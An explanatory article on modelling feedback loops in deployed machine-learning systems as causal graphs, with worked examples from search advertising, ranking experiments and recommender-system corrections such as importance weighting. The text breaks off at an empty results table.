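# Causal graphs of feedback loops in deployed machine-learning systems, and when the cycles can be removed

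## Drawing a model's effect on its own training data as a causal graph

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose rules an algorithm has fitted to past data. Its output may be a forecast, a score, a ranking or text. Developers usually retrain a model from time to time, meaning they refit it on newer data. Once people use the model, its outputs influence what they do, and their actions influence what happens and what gets recorded. Developers then train the next version on those records. A path from a model's outputs through the world to the next version's training data is a feedback cycle.

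Such cycles can arise wherever people react to predictions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives examples including election polls, epidemic forecasts, credit scores, online recommendations and traffic estimates. The reaction can push the outcome toward the prediction, as when users click on what a recommender ranks highly, or away from it, as when drivers all follow a recommended route and jam it. A prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts is called a performative prediction. The term is recent, but Hardt notes that economists were writing about such forecasts almost a century ago. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review 84 works related to performative prediction.

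A causal graph can show each path by which a model affects its own training data, and the arrow that someone would have to remove to block that path.

### Variables, arrows and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The causes and effects are variables, which are quantities or conditions that can take different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas connection and the knob determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well done the meat is, if there is meat on the grill. Each dependence has an equation, such as Flame = Gas level × Igniter, and an arrow runs from each variable on the right-hand side to the one on the left. No arrow runs from the knob to the meat, because the knob affects the meat only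 through the gas and the flame. Whether a cause counts as direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. For example, someone might pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match. The flame then no longer depends on the knob or the igniter, so the arrows into Flame are removed, while the arrow from Flame to the meat stays. An intervention that sets X to x is written do(X = x), so do(Flame = 1) sets a low flame. It affects only variables that can be reached by following the remaining arrows forward from Flame, so the meat cooks differently but the knob stays where it was. Randomized trials are meant to be interventions in this sense. A coin flip decides which patients take a drug, so the usual influences on that choice, such as education or health insurance, no longer affect it.

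Observing a variable's value is different from setting it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a paper on advertising in the Bing search engine, illustrates the difference with records of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350. Yet surgery succeeded more often for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had used the less invasive procedure mostly for small stones, the milder condition, so stone size influenced both the treatment and the result.

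One can estimate the success rate if every patient had surgery by weighting surgery's success rate for each stone size by that size's share of all 700 patients. Doing this for both treatments gives about 83% for surgery and 78% for the other procedure, the reverse of the raw figures. Variables that permit such a calculation form an adjustment set. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on causation between time series, points out that the graph's arrows alone determine whether a set is valid. This helps only if the graph is right. An unrecorded cause of both treatment and result would bias the estimate, and the error could not be detected from the records.

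### Cycles as loops and as unrolled graphs

A cycle is a path of arrows that leads from a variable back to itself. Standard causal graphs have no cycles, because causes come before their effects. Feedback appears as a cycle only when one node, such as "the model" or "the data", stands for many moments at once. Drawing a separate copy of each variable for each time step removes the cycle. This year's model affects this year's data, which affect next year's model, and no arrow points back in time. Butler and colleagues call this unrolled graph the full graph. They contrast it with a summary graph, which has one node per variable and leaves out the delays, so it may contain cycles. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* unrolls a search engine's effect on its users by chaining copies of the graph for a single results page. The ads that a user sees and clicks on one page influence what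 the same user is looking for at the next query.

*The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (directed acyclic graphs), a 2025 paper, discusses a cycle in which sleep affects how much caffeine people consume and, over a longer period, caffeine affects how they sleep. Splitting sleep into sleep before the caffeine and sleep after it removes the cycle, but this requires measurements at finer intervals, and the new variables may not mean quite what the old one meant. Where two things influence each other at high frequency, as in stock markets, it may not be possible to draw a useful unrolled graph. Deployed models are easier to unroll than most systems because a new version normally has a release date and a training set that ends on a known day.

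The loop drawing is still useful for questions about the long run. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) describes one natural way to read it, in which the equations are update rules that compute each variable at time t+1 from the values at time t, and the analyst studies the values at which the variables stop changing. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, give the example of a room with a thermostat. Someone who cares only about the long run can replace the loop with the room's heat balance, which determines how far the heating valve must be open for a given setpoint and outside temperature. The replacement is valid if only one valve opening satisfies the balance.

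A causal graph with a cycle can show where retraining would settle, but finding out whether retraining gets there requires the unrolled graph, which has a separate copy of each variable for each time step. For example, if someone tunes a digital thermostat too aggressively, the valve swings back and forth by growing amounts, although the calculated settling point has not moved. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) gives the simplest arithmetic case, in which two variables influence each other with strengths a and b. The equations have exactly one solution unless ab equals 1, but step-by-step adjustment reaches that solution only if ab lies between −1 and 1.

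### From a model's output to its next training set

For a deployed model, the unrolled graph has this backbone, with a number for each version:

model 1 → output 1 → decision 1 → outcome 1 → record 1 → model 2 → output 2 → …

Suppose a shop uses a model to forecast demand. The forecast determines how much the shop orders, the order affects what it can sell, and the shop trains its next model on the recorded sales. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, explain how such a record can mislead. If a predicted shortage prompts early restocking, the shortage never happens and recorded sales stay flat. A shop with naturally steady demand would have the same flat record, so the next model may learn that demand is steady.

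The backbone leaves out the steps before the output. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes these steps for systems that make decisions about people. A person enters the process, for example by applying for a loan. The lender cannot directly measure the traits that matter for the decision, such as the ability to repay, so it measures features that stand in for them, such as a credit score. The model computes a prediction from these features. An outcome follows the decision, and the features and outcome together can join the dataset for the next round of training. The decision can feed back into this sequence at five places, which cover every case in the 24 papers that Pagan and colleagues reviewed.

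One way a model can affect its training data is by changing who appears in it. Voice assistants have worked less well for non-native speakers than for native ones. If non-native speakers stop using the product, its later training data come from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers. The developer can easily miss this, because the people who had trouble are no longer in the data.

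Decisions can also change a person's real traits. For example, news articles influence their readers' political opinions, so a recommender that promotes a certain kind of article shifts those opinions, which affect what the readers click on later.

Measured features can change even when the traits behind them do not. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so the decision to lend changes an input to later models. Similarly, the time users spend looking at an item depends on what the recommender showed them, whether or not their interests have changed.

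A model's prediction can also affect the outcome itself. A lender that expects a default may grant the loan at a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. According to Pagan and colleagues, this effect closes a cycle only if someone uses the outcome again, for instance to retrain the model. A prediction can therefore be performative without any feedback into training.

The training set comes last in the graph. A hiring model can learn how well candidates do the job only from those the employer hired. Outcomes recorded only for cases that an earlier decision let through are called selective labels. If every case entered the dataset regardless of the decision, there would be no arrow from the decision to the training set.

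A single system can have several of these arrows, and a lending system can have all of them. The people a system makes decisions about may also respond to it deliberately. Applicants to a college that publishes its admission rule can study harder, which changes a real trait, or practice only for the entrance test, which changes only a measured feature.

The effect can be harmful or helpful. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups, one of which was less interested in the item on average. Users left if the system did not recommend the item to them, and the probability that a newcomer belonged to a group equalled that group's current share of users. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. In another run, the system at first underestimated one group's interest, but feedback into the measured features removed the error because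 the system kept updating them with new, accurate information about what users liked. Both results come from a small artificial model, so they are evidence that an arrow can have these effects, but not of how large the effects are on a real platform.

### Cutting, adjusting and settling

Breaking a feedback loop can mean different things. The strictest sense is cutting a path, which means changing the system to remove an arrow from the cycle. For example, a shop that orders the same quantity every week has no arrow from the forecast to the order. A holdout is a set of cases, preferably random, on which the operator withholds the model's output or does not act on it, so it cuts the path only for those cases. In the notation of interventions, the operator sets the decision for these cases from outside, which removes the arrow from the output to the decision.

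Adjustment leaves the path in place and statistically corrects the bias that the path introduces into the data, as in the kidney stone calculation. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) proposes an algorithm of this type, despite its title. The recommendations still influence what users rate, and the algorithm estimates how users would rate items if an intervention chose the recommendations. Adjustment needs a good record of what the system did. Xie and colleagues recommend that operators store the model version, the forecast, the rule that turned it into an action, the action, any human override and the outcome together. They add that such a log only shows what the action was. To estimate its effect, an analyst also needs assumptions about how the process works, or some deliberate variation in the actions.

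An operator can let the cycle settle by retraining and redeploying until the model stops changing, but this does not remove the cycle or correct for its effects. The model has then reached a stable point, where retraining leaves it unchanged because it already fits the data its own use produces. Hardt describes retraining as the way to cope with performativity in all applications, and it reaches a stable point if the model's influence on the data is weak enough.

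Analysts sometimes leave the arrow out of the graph by assuming that what happens in one case has no effect on later cases. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* calls this an isolation assumption. The paper explicitly makes the assumption and recommends measuring extra quantities that would reveal its failure, such as ad relevance as rated by human judges. This approach is reasonable for a few weeks of data, but the omitted effect still exists and can add up over a longer period.

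### Where a person can stand in the graph

A blind label is a training label from a person or process that the model's output has not influenced, so the graph has no directed path from the output to the label. Hiding the output from the labeler is not enough. For example, an analyst might estimate demand from a shop's sales figures without ever seeing the model's forecast. But the shop used the forecast to order stock, and its sales depended on that stock, so the forecast still influenced the analyst's label.

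A person can also review the model's decisions and override some of them. The graph then contains the path output → person → decision. Pagan and colleagues note that human decision-makers may consider outside information, and they write the human's decision rule as a function of that information, the features and the prediction. The arrow from the output to the person would be absent only if the person decided the same way whatever the output was, and then there would be little reason to display it. Adding a reviewer who sees the output therefore usually doesn't remove the output's effect on the decision. People rely on a model's output to different degrees, and a strong-minded reviewer may weaken that effect considerably. Overrides can also greatly improve individual decisions. But if they go into the training set as corrections, the next model learns from judgments that the previous model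 helped to form.

Finally, a person can be required to approve the training data or the release of a new version. This puts a gate on the arrow from the record to the next model, or on the arrow from that model to its use. A refusal cuts the path for that round, but the old version stays in service and its outputs keep influencing orders and sales. An approval lets the data through with any effect earlier outputs had on them, so the gate's value depends on whether the reviewer can recognize that effect. This is difficult in the shop's case, because its flat sales figures would look the same if demand were steady.

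### A worked example

Suppose a film site displays, next to a certain film, a forecast of the share of visitors who will watch it. If the site hides the forecast, 20% of visitors watch. If it shows a forecast q, some visitors follow the crowd, and the probability of watching becomes

0.2 + 0.5q.

This is a simple case of the setup Hardt analyzes, in which the average outcome equals a stable part that does not depend on the model, plus the forecast multiplied by a feedback strength. Here the stable part is 0.2 and the feedback strength is 0.5.

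The first model trains on data from before the site showed any forecast, so it forecasts 0.2. With that number on display, 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 of the visitors watch. The retrained model forecasts 0.30, which raises the share to 0.35. The next rounds give 0.375 and 0.3875, and the distance to 0.4 halves each time. The limit solves q = 0.2 + 0.5q, so 0.4 is the stable point. (Other response curves can have several stable points.)

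At 0.4 the forecast is perfectly accurate, and half of the viewing it predicts is its own effect. Accuracy alone does not reveal this effect or its direction. For example, if a navigation service shows drivers the probability q that a road will jam, and they respond by avoiding the road, the true probability might be 0.6 − 0.5q. Starting from 0.6, retraining gives 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375, and also converges to 0.4. Both services end up correctly forecasting a 40% probability, but without the forecasts the figures would be 20% for the film and 60% for the jam.

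Adjustment can recover the hidden quantities, and Hardt proves that three successive versions are enough in this model. The film site's first three forecasts are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35. The second step is half as large as the first, so the feedback strength is 0.5. The stable part is then 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.2, and the stable point is 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The calculation assumes that nothing else changed in the meantime. If the film won a prize after the second version was trained, and the stable part rose to 0.25, the third forecast would be 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40. The two steps would then be equal, and the analyst would infer a feedback strength of 1, for which the formula gives no stable point, although the true stable point would be 0.5.

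The site could instead hide the forecast from a random group of visitors and train only on their data. The forecast can't affect these visitors' labels, so the feedback cycle is gone. In this group 20% watch, and every new version forecasts 0.2 however often the site retrains. But when the site shows the forecast of 0.2 to everyone else, 30% of them watch.

| Forecast | Share who watch if the site hides it | Share who watch if the site shows it |
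|---|---|---|
| 0.20, from blind labels | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.40, from repeated retraining | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The blind labels are accurate only for a world in which the forecast stays hidden. They cut the path from the forecast to the training data, but the arrow from the forecast to the visitors remains, and the site could remove it only by no longer showing the forecast. The right figure to use depends on the purpose. A site that ranks films by how much visitors want to see them unprompted needs 0.2, while a site that has to rent enough servers for the evening needs the share who will watch when the forecast is shown.

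## Search advertising: finding feedback with small random changes

Search engines auction ad space each time someone enters a query. Léon Bottou of Microsoft and eight colleagues drew the causal graph of this process for Bing in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*. The model that estimates how likely users are to click on an ad also helps decide which ads they see, so its next training set depends on its own estimates. The researchers made small random changes to a setting of the live system and used the results to estimate what would have happened under other settings.

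### From the query to the click and its price

An advertiser writes an ad, chooses keywords and enters a bid, which is the most it will pay for a click. When a query matches the keywords, a statistical model estimates the probability that the user will click the ad. The search engine multiplies the bid by this probability to get a rank score, and the ads with the highest scores get the best positions. An ad can appear in the mainline, the prominent area above the search results, only if its score also reaches a minimum called the reserve. The advertiser pays only for clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have won the same position.

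Suppose one ad has a bid of $1 and a click probability of 5%, and another has a bid of $2 and a click probability of 2%. The scores are 0.05 and 0.04, so the first ad wins. A bid of $0.80 would have been enough to match the second ad's score, so that is the price of a click.

The graph for a single results page has these variables:

| Variable | Direct causes | Do the engine's designers know the rule? |
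|---|---|---|
| Query | What the user wants | No |
| Eligible ads and their bids | Query, stock of ads | Yes |
| Scores (click probabilities and reserves) | Query, eligible ads | Yes |
| Ad slate (which ads appear, and where) | Eligible ads, bids, scores | Yes |
| Click prices | Eligible ads, bids, scores | Yes |
| Clicks | Ad slate, what the user wants | No |
| Revenue | Clicks, click prices | Yes |

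The graph has no arrow from the scores or the prices to the clicks, because users cannot see either. The scores can affect clicks only by changing the ad slate.

What the user wants influences almost everything on the page, which makes ordinary records hard to interpret. In three hours of Bing data, users clicked on the second mainline ad on 7.5% of pages where the model gave the top ad a high click probability, and on 6.2% of pages where it gave a low one. People who want to buy something click more on all ads, and the model gives higher estimates for their queries, so this difference doesn't show that a top ad with a high estimate helps the ad below it. When the researchers separated the pages by the second ad's own estimate, the difference reversed, as in the kidney stone records. On pages where the second ad's estimate was low, its click rate was 4.8% when the top ad's estimate was high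 and 5.1% when it was low. On pages where the second ad's estimate was high, the rates were 15.6% and 18.1%.

### Slower cycles through users, advertisers and the click model

The single-page graph leaves out slower effects. Users who see many irrelevant ads may learn to ignore ads or switch to another search engine. Advertisers compare what their clicks cost with the business those clicks bring and adjust their bids, and the most active do so every 15 minutes. The clicks also become training data for the next click model. *Computational Advertising & Causality* (Bottou, 2013), a set of tutorial slides, adds a cycle through the hundreds of engineers who change the system after studying its data.

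Bottou uses an invented example to show how the cycle through the click model can go wrong. Two queries, "cheap diamonds" and "google", are equally common, and the engine shows one of three ads. People who search for "cheap diamonds" click on an ad for cheap jewelry 7% of the time, one for cheap automobiles 2% of the time and one for engagement rings 9% of the time. People who search for "google" click 2% of the time, whichever ad they see. If the engine picks ads at random, the average click rate is 4%.

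Now suppose the engine trains a model whose only input is whether the query and the ad share a word. "Cheap diamonds" shares a word with the jewelry and automobile ads, and the click rate for these two combinations is 4.5%, compared with 3.75% for all the others. The engine therefore stops showing engagement rings to people who search for cheap diamonds, and the average click rate falls to 3.25%.

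Retraining on the new clicks does not help. The estimate for ads that share a word stays at 4.5%, and the estimate for the others falls to 2%, which is correct for the combinations still on display. The model has reached a stable point that excludes the best ad. If an engineer later added a feature to identify that ad, there would be no data to show its value. Bottou's remedy is to explore by sometimes showing ads that the model would not choose.

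### The isolation assumption

Statistical estimates need repeated trials, but an unrolled graph that links every page Bing ever served is a single trial. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* therefore relies on an isolation assumption, that one page does not affect another. Formally, what the user wants and the stock of ads are drawn together for each page, independently of other pages, from an unknown but fixed distribution. Each of the millions of page views then counts as a separate trial.

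Each page slightly affects the satisfaction of one user and a few advertisers, and the combined effect becomes measurable after a few weeks. For example, lowering the reserve puts more ads in the mainline and can raise revenue at first. If the extra ads are irrelevant, users may later click less or leave, and an analysis that assumes one page does not affect later ones will miss this loss.

How an operator should randomize depends on which effect it wants to measure. To measure the immediate effect, it can choose a setting at random for each page, so that every user sees a mixture of settings and has little reason to change their habits. To measure users' slow reactions, it must keep the same users on the same setting for a long time. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes an experiment of this second kind on a platform where people search for apps. For 66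 days, about 10% of the platform's users saw between one and six ads per search, with the number fixed for each user. The experiment covered 5.06 million users and 26.3 million searches.

Advertisers are harder to separate into groups, because each auction involves several of them. If an operator assigned half of the advertisers to a new version of the auction, many auctions would include advertisers from both halves, and neither version would be right for those auctions. According to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, controlling for users and advertisers at the same time is probably impossible.

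### Estimating what another setting would have done

Suppose the engine picks a setting at random for each page and records the setting and the clicks. An analyst can use these records to estimate how many clicks a different way of picking settings would have brought. The method, importance weighting, gives each page a weight equal to the probability of its setting under the new rule divided by the probability under the old one:

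estimated clicks per page = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × P\*(qᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ) / P(qᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ)

Here n is the number of pages, yᵢ is the number of clicks on page i, and qᵢ stands for the scores, including the reserve, that the engine used for query xᵢ and eligible ads aᵢ. P describes how the engine actually set the scores, and P\* describes the alternative. The rest of the graph is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the analyst does not need to know how users decide what to click. (Recommender systems can use similar weights to correct for what they chose to show.)

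For example, suppose an engine used a low reserve on 800 randomly chosen pages and a high reserve on another 200. The low-reserve pages got 160 clicks and the high-reserve pages got 30. To estimate the clicks per page if each reserve were used on half of the pages, the analyst gives the low-reserve pages a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the high-reserve pages a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimate is (160 × 0.625 + 30 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 0.175 clicks per page.

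The method works badly for settings that the engine rarely used. If it had used the high reserve on only 1% of the 1,000 pages, each of those ten pages would have had a weight of 50, and a single extra click would have raised the estimate by 0.05. The Microsoft researchers therefore left out pages with very large weights and calculated how much error leaving them out could cause. They reported one margin of error that reflects having too few pages, which more data of the same kind will narrow. They also reported a margin for too little variation in the settings, which will narrow only if the engine tries a broader range of random settings.

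In one Bing experiment, researchers multiplied the mainline reserve on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and was between 0.52 and 1.74 for 95% of pages. Over five weeks they collected data on 22 million results pages and used it to estimate how other reserves would have changed mainline ads, clicks and revenue per page. As a check, they ran the system with reserves about 18% lower on a separate, equally large group of pages. The measurements on these pages closely matched the estimates. The estimates quickly became uncertain for reserves outside the range the random multipliers covered.

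The causal graph made the estimates more precise. Because users do not see the scores, two reserves that produce the same slate (the same ads in the same positions) must lead to the same clicks. The researchers could therefore weight each page using the probabilities of its slate instead of the probabilities of its exact reserve. If the old rule produces a certain slate 22% of the time and the new rule produces it 34% of the time, the weight is 34/22, or about 1.5, however unusual the exact reserve was. This widened the range of reserves for which they could accurately estimate clicks. To estimate revenue, they also needed a variable for click prices, because the scores affect revenue through the prices as well as through the slate.

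### How advertisers would respond

These estimates leave out the advertisers' reactions. To include them, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* uses quasi-static analysis, a method from physics. The method assumes that the search engine changes a setting so slowly that advertisers have always finished adjusting their bids. The system therefore stays at equilibrium, where no advertiser would gain by changing its bid, and the analyst calculates how a small change in the setting would move this equilibrium.

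The calculation starts with what a click is worth to each advertiser. A rational advertiser raises its bid until the extra clicks cost as much as they are worth, so at equilibrium

value of a click = extra cost from a slightly higher bid / extra clicks from a slightly higher bid.

If a slightly higher bid would bring 10 more clicks a day and add $8 to the bill, the advertiser must value a click at $0.80. The search engine cannot randomize the bids to measure these effects, because advertisers expect to pay prices based on the bids they entered. But the rank score is the bid times the click probability, so multiplying the click probability by a random number changes the ad's position just as multiplying the bid would, and the engine can still charge prices based on the real bids.

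The analyst then holds the click values fixed and calculates how the bids would move after a small change in a setting θ. The total effect on a quantity Y, such as revenue per page, is

dY/dθ = ∂Y/∂θ + Σ (∂Y/∂bₐ) × (dbₐ/dθ).

The first term is the immediate effect if all bids stay the same, and the sum adds the effect of each advertiser changing its bid bₐ. For example, if a higher reserve reduces revenue by 0.3% at the old bids and the advertisers' new bids recover 0.2%, the long-run loss is 0.1%.

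This method covers only advertisers whose ads appear often enough for the analyst to estimate their values. It leaves out companies that did not bid before but might after the change, and for advertisers with extremely high bids it gives only a minimum value. Advertisers also know less about the effects of their bids than the theory assumes. The researchers argue that the method is still reasonable for the most active advertisers, who have probably tried small changes and kept the bids that worked best. The same equations could include users' reactions, but this would require experiments on how users respond to ad quality.

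### Adding noise to predictions at Google

The Bing estimates depend on knowing the paths between the changed setting and the clicks. In a large company, many models may use one another's outputs, and nobody may know all the paths. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) describes a method developed at Google for detecting feedback without knowing its path. The paper's example is a model that predicts whether a search result is news, partly from how often users click on it. If the search engine features results that the model rates as likely to be news, those results get more clicks, which raises the model's next prediction for them.

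They define feedback as the difference between two versions of tomorrow's prediction for the same case. One is made after today's prediction has had a chance to affect the world, and the other is what the model would have predicted if nobody had used today's prediction. Only one of these can be observed. Comparing today's predictions with tomorrow's is not enough to detect feedback, because they would be similar even without it.

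Wager and colleagues therefore add a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it. This number is independent of everything else, so if it is related to tomorrow's prediction, today's output must have influenced that prediction. (Under some conditions, analysts can estimate a prediction's effect without such an experiment.) In the simplest case, raising today's prediction by 1 raises tomorrow's by β, and the estimate is the slope of a regression line:

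estimated β = Cov(tomorrow's prediction, noise) / Var(noise)

If adding 0.1 to today's predictions raises tomorrow's by 0.03 on average, the estimate of β is 0.3. Its standard error is roughly σ/(s√n), where σ is the standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions, s is that of the noise and n is the number of cases. With σ = 1, s = 0.1 and 10,000 cases, the standard error is 0.1, so a β of 0.3 would probably be detectable but a β of 0.05 would not. The analyst can reduce the standard error by first subtracting the part of tomorrow's prediction that can be forecast from today's. If this removes 99% of the variance, the standard error falls to 0.01 without more noise or data.

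Feedback need not be proportional to the prediction. For example, the search engine might feature a result only if its score passes a threshold. In such cases the method fits a curve that can include a jump.

The pilot study used a classifier from a working search engine but simulated the feedback. Wager and colleagues took about 100,000 historical records and used half of them to fit the model. They applied about six feedback rules to the other half. These rules raised some of the model's inputs by random amounts if its previous prediction was above a threshold. They simulated five periods and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The fit was imperfect but recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the rules did not follow the additive formula that the method assumes. This is good evidence that the method can detect realistic feedback, but it does not show whether Google's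 live system had any.

The method compares cases that received different amounts of noise, so it cannot detect an effect that raises every prediction equally. It also keeps the model's rules fixed, so it detects feedback through the model's inputs, such as click rates, but not through retraining.

### How strongly a ranking steers clicks

Other researchers have measured the strength of the arrow from a search page's layout to clicks. *Performative Power* (2022) cites an observational study of search ads by Narayanan and Kalyanam, in which showing an ad in the first position instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per display, or 21% of the average click rate in the second position.

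In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment on ordinary search results without access to the search engine's systems. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that could rearrange a results page before they saw it. For each new search, the extension randomly chose the original page or one of six altered versions, such as one with the first two results swapped. Over five months, this produced 45,625 usable clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

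Swapping the first two results reduced the click rate of Google's top result from 43% to 24%. Swapping the first and third reduced the top result's clicks by more than half. In searches for which Google displays a box of shopping offers, moving the top result down one place while showing ads and shopping boxes reduced its clicks by 66%, compared with leaving it first and hiding the ads and boxes.

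Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all of these rankings are close to stable points. A model that ranked results by clicks would therefore tend to keep its starting order. The clicks still contained some information about quality, because Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did there. The participants were not a representative sample, so the exact percentages may differ for the general public. However, in its antitrust case about Google's shopping service, the European Commission found that moving a result down two places had a similar effect in the UK.

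Adding an AI-written answer to the page can have a comparable effect. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) studied the summaries that Google displays above or among its results for some searches. In a two-week experiment with 1,065 people in the United States, a browser extension hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results when the summary was visible and 0.61 when it was hidden. Clicks on ads did not noticeably change. In a later article, they put the reduction in ordinary clicks at 39.8%. The training data for a ranking model that learns from such clicks would need to record which pages had a summary. Otherwise, the model could rank results too low because a summary had reduced their clicks.

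### What randomization costs and what it leaves in place

Randomizing the reserves on Bing slightly increased the number of mainline ads per page compared with the unmodified system, and the differences in clicks and revenue were not statistically significant. But larger changes can be a problem. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that an experiment on Bing for the European Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because of how users reacted to the poorer results. Operators also have reasons to avoid some settings altogether, such as those they know attract fraudulent advertisers.

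In Bottou's example with the three ads, the best possible choices give an average click rate of 5.5%. Suppose the engine shows random ads on 5% of pages, trains only on those pages and uses a feature that identifies the engagement-ring ad. It can then learn to show that ad to people who search for cheap diamonds. The average click rate becomes 0.95 × 5.5% + 0.05 × 4% = 5.425%, which is 0.075 percentage points below the best possible rate. Without the random pages, the engine stays at 3.25%.

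Training only on these random pages makes them a holdout and cuts the direct path from the model's choice of ads to its training data. The path remains if the engine adds random variation but still trains on every page. In the Bing experiment, the scores still determined which ads appeared, and in Google's method, the noisy predictions still influence the world. A holdout doesn't remove the slower cycles, because the same people see both the random and the ordinary pages. If users learn to ignore ads because of the model's choices on ordinary pages, they will click less on the random pages too. Advertisers also set their bids based on their results across all pages, and those bids determine how much the engine earns from each page.

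## Recommender systems: correcting for what the system chose to show

A recommender system chooses films, products or posts for each user, largely by learning what that user and similar users liked before. People mostly rate or click on items the system shows them, so its training data depend on its own earlier choices. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Karl Krauth, Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan propose correcting for this by weighting each rating according to how likely the system was to show that item. The correction assumes that recommendations do not change what people like, but an experiment on the social network X suggests that they sometimes do.

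### How earlier recommendations bias the fit

The unrolled graph repeats the same steps in every round:

recommendations 1 → ratings 1 → fitted preferences 1 → recommendations 2 → ratings 2 → …

The fitted preferences are the model's estimate of what each user likes, based on all the data so far. The users' true preferences, which nobody can observe, have an arrow to the ratings in every round. The graph has no arrow from the recommendations to the true preferences.

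Developers usually pool the ratings from all rounds and fit the model as if each round were an independent sample. This would be correct if the recommendations were random. Otherwise, early ratings influence which items get ratings later, and the pooled data contain too many ratings of the kinds of items the system already favored.

In an example from Krauth, Wang and Jordan, viewer A likes drama and horror, and viewer B likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system first recommends a drama to both. Both rate it highly, so the system recommends more dramas, which also get high ratings. The system then wrongly treats the two viewers as having the same taste. A system that picked films at random would eventually show both of them a science fiction film, and only B would rate it highly.

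The bias is easy to calculate for a crude model that fits one average rating per viewer. Suppose a viewer gives every drama five stars and every horror film one star, and the system has shown nine dramas and one horror film. The average is 4.6, but it would be 3 if the system had shown both genres equally often. A model with a separate estimate for each genre would avoid this error, but its estimate for horror would still rest on a single rating.

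### Weighting each rating

The algorithm's name is CAFL, for "causal adjustment for feedback loops". It estimates

P(ratings | do(recommendations = a)),

the distribution of ratings after an intervention that removes the arrow from the fitted preferences to the recommendations. Earlier ratings then no longer influence which items users rate next.

The real data come from a system that still has this arrow, so CAFL needs an adjustment set. In the graph, the only direct cause of a round's recommendations is the previous round's fitted preferences. Recommendations and ratings are also related through a path that does not involve any effect of one on the other:

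recommendations 2 ← fitted preferences 1 ← ratings 1 ← true preferences → ratings 2

Holding the fitted preferences constant blocks this path. The operator's own model calculated them, so the operator does not need to know users' ages or other characteristics. But if the site also promotes horror films every October, when more people want to watch them, the month has to be in the adjustment set too.

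In practice, the operator records the probability with which the system showed each item to each user, given the fitted preferences at the time. When it retrains the model, it divides each rating's contribution to the training loss (the total error that training tries to minimize) by this probability:

loss = Σ (rating − predicted rating)² / P(item shown to user | previous fitted preferences)

This is a form of importance weighting, which the Bing researchers used to evaluate other settings. In the example with the crude model, suppose the system showed a drama with probability 0.9 and a horror film with probability 0.1. Each drama rating gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and the horror rating gets a weight of 10. The weighted average is (9 × 1.11 × 5 + 10 × 1) / (9 × 1.11 + 10) = 3, the same as if the system had shown both genres equally often.

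These weights require every item to have some chance of appearing in every round. Many services break this rule because they never recommend the same item to the same user twice. After the first time, the probability is zero and the weight would be infinite. CAFL fills the gap with the rating from the round in which the user did see the item. If the service makes one recommendation per round, a rating from round s has this weight when the operator retrains after round t:

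weight = N/(N − s) × [(t − s) + (N − t)/(N − s + 1) × 1/P]

N is the number of possible user-item pairs, and P is the probability of showing this pair in round s. The term t − s compensates for the later rounds in which the pair could not appear again. The fraction in front of 1/P corrects for any one pair being less likely to appear in an early round, when more pairs are available.

In an example with one user, ten films and three rounds, if the system showed the first film with probability 0.5, that film's rating has a weight of 10/9 × (2 + 0.7 × 2), or about 3.8. If the probability was 0.05, the weight is about 17.8. If the system had picked every film at random, all three ratings would have a weight of 10, so the correction would change nothing.

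Filling the gap this way requires three assumptions. Recommending one item must not affect ratings of other items or ratings by other users in the same round. Every user-item pair must have had a chance of appearing in at least one round. And a user must respond to an item in the same way whenever the system shows it.

### Tests in simulated environments

Krauth, Wang and Jordan tested CAFL only in simulations, using one artificial environment and one whose users and items came from a model of real film ratings. They compared CAFL with ordinary retraining and with a model that learned from ratings of randomly chosen items but still recommended what it predicted users would like. On 100,000 randomly chosen pairs, CAFL predicted ratings and rankings more accurately than ordinary retraining, but the model trained on randomly chosen items did better still in most cases.

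The random test set is important because a biased recommender can look accurate when tested on feedback to its own recommendations. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, points out that only recommended items get feedback, so adding this feedback to the test data also biases the evaluation.

Another simulation, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, compared CAFL with earlier corrections. Each model trained on 20 ratings per user. After the first round, the simulated system was ten times as likely to show a user one of their 100 top-ranked items as any other unseen item.

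| Correction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
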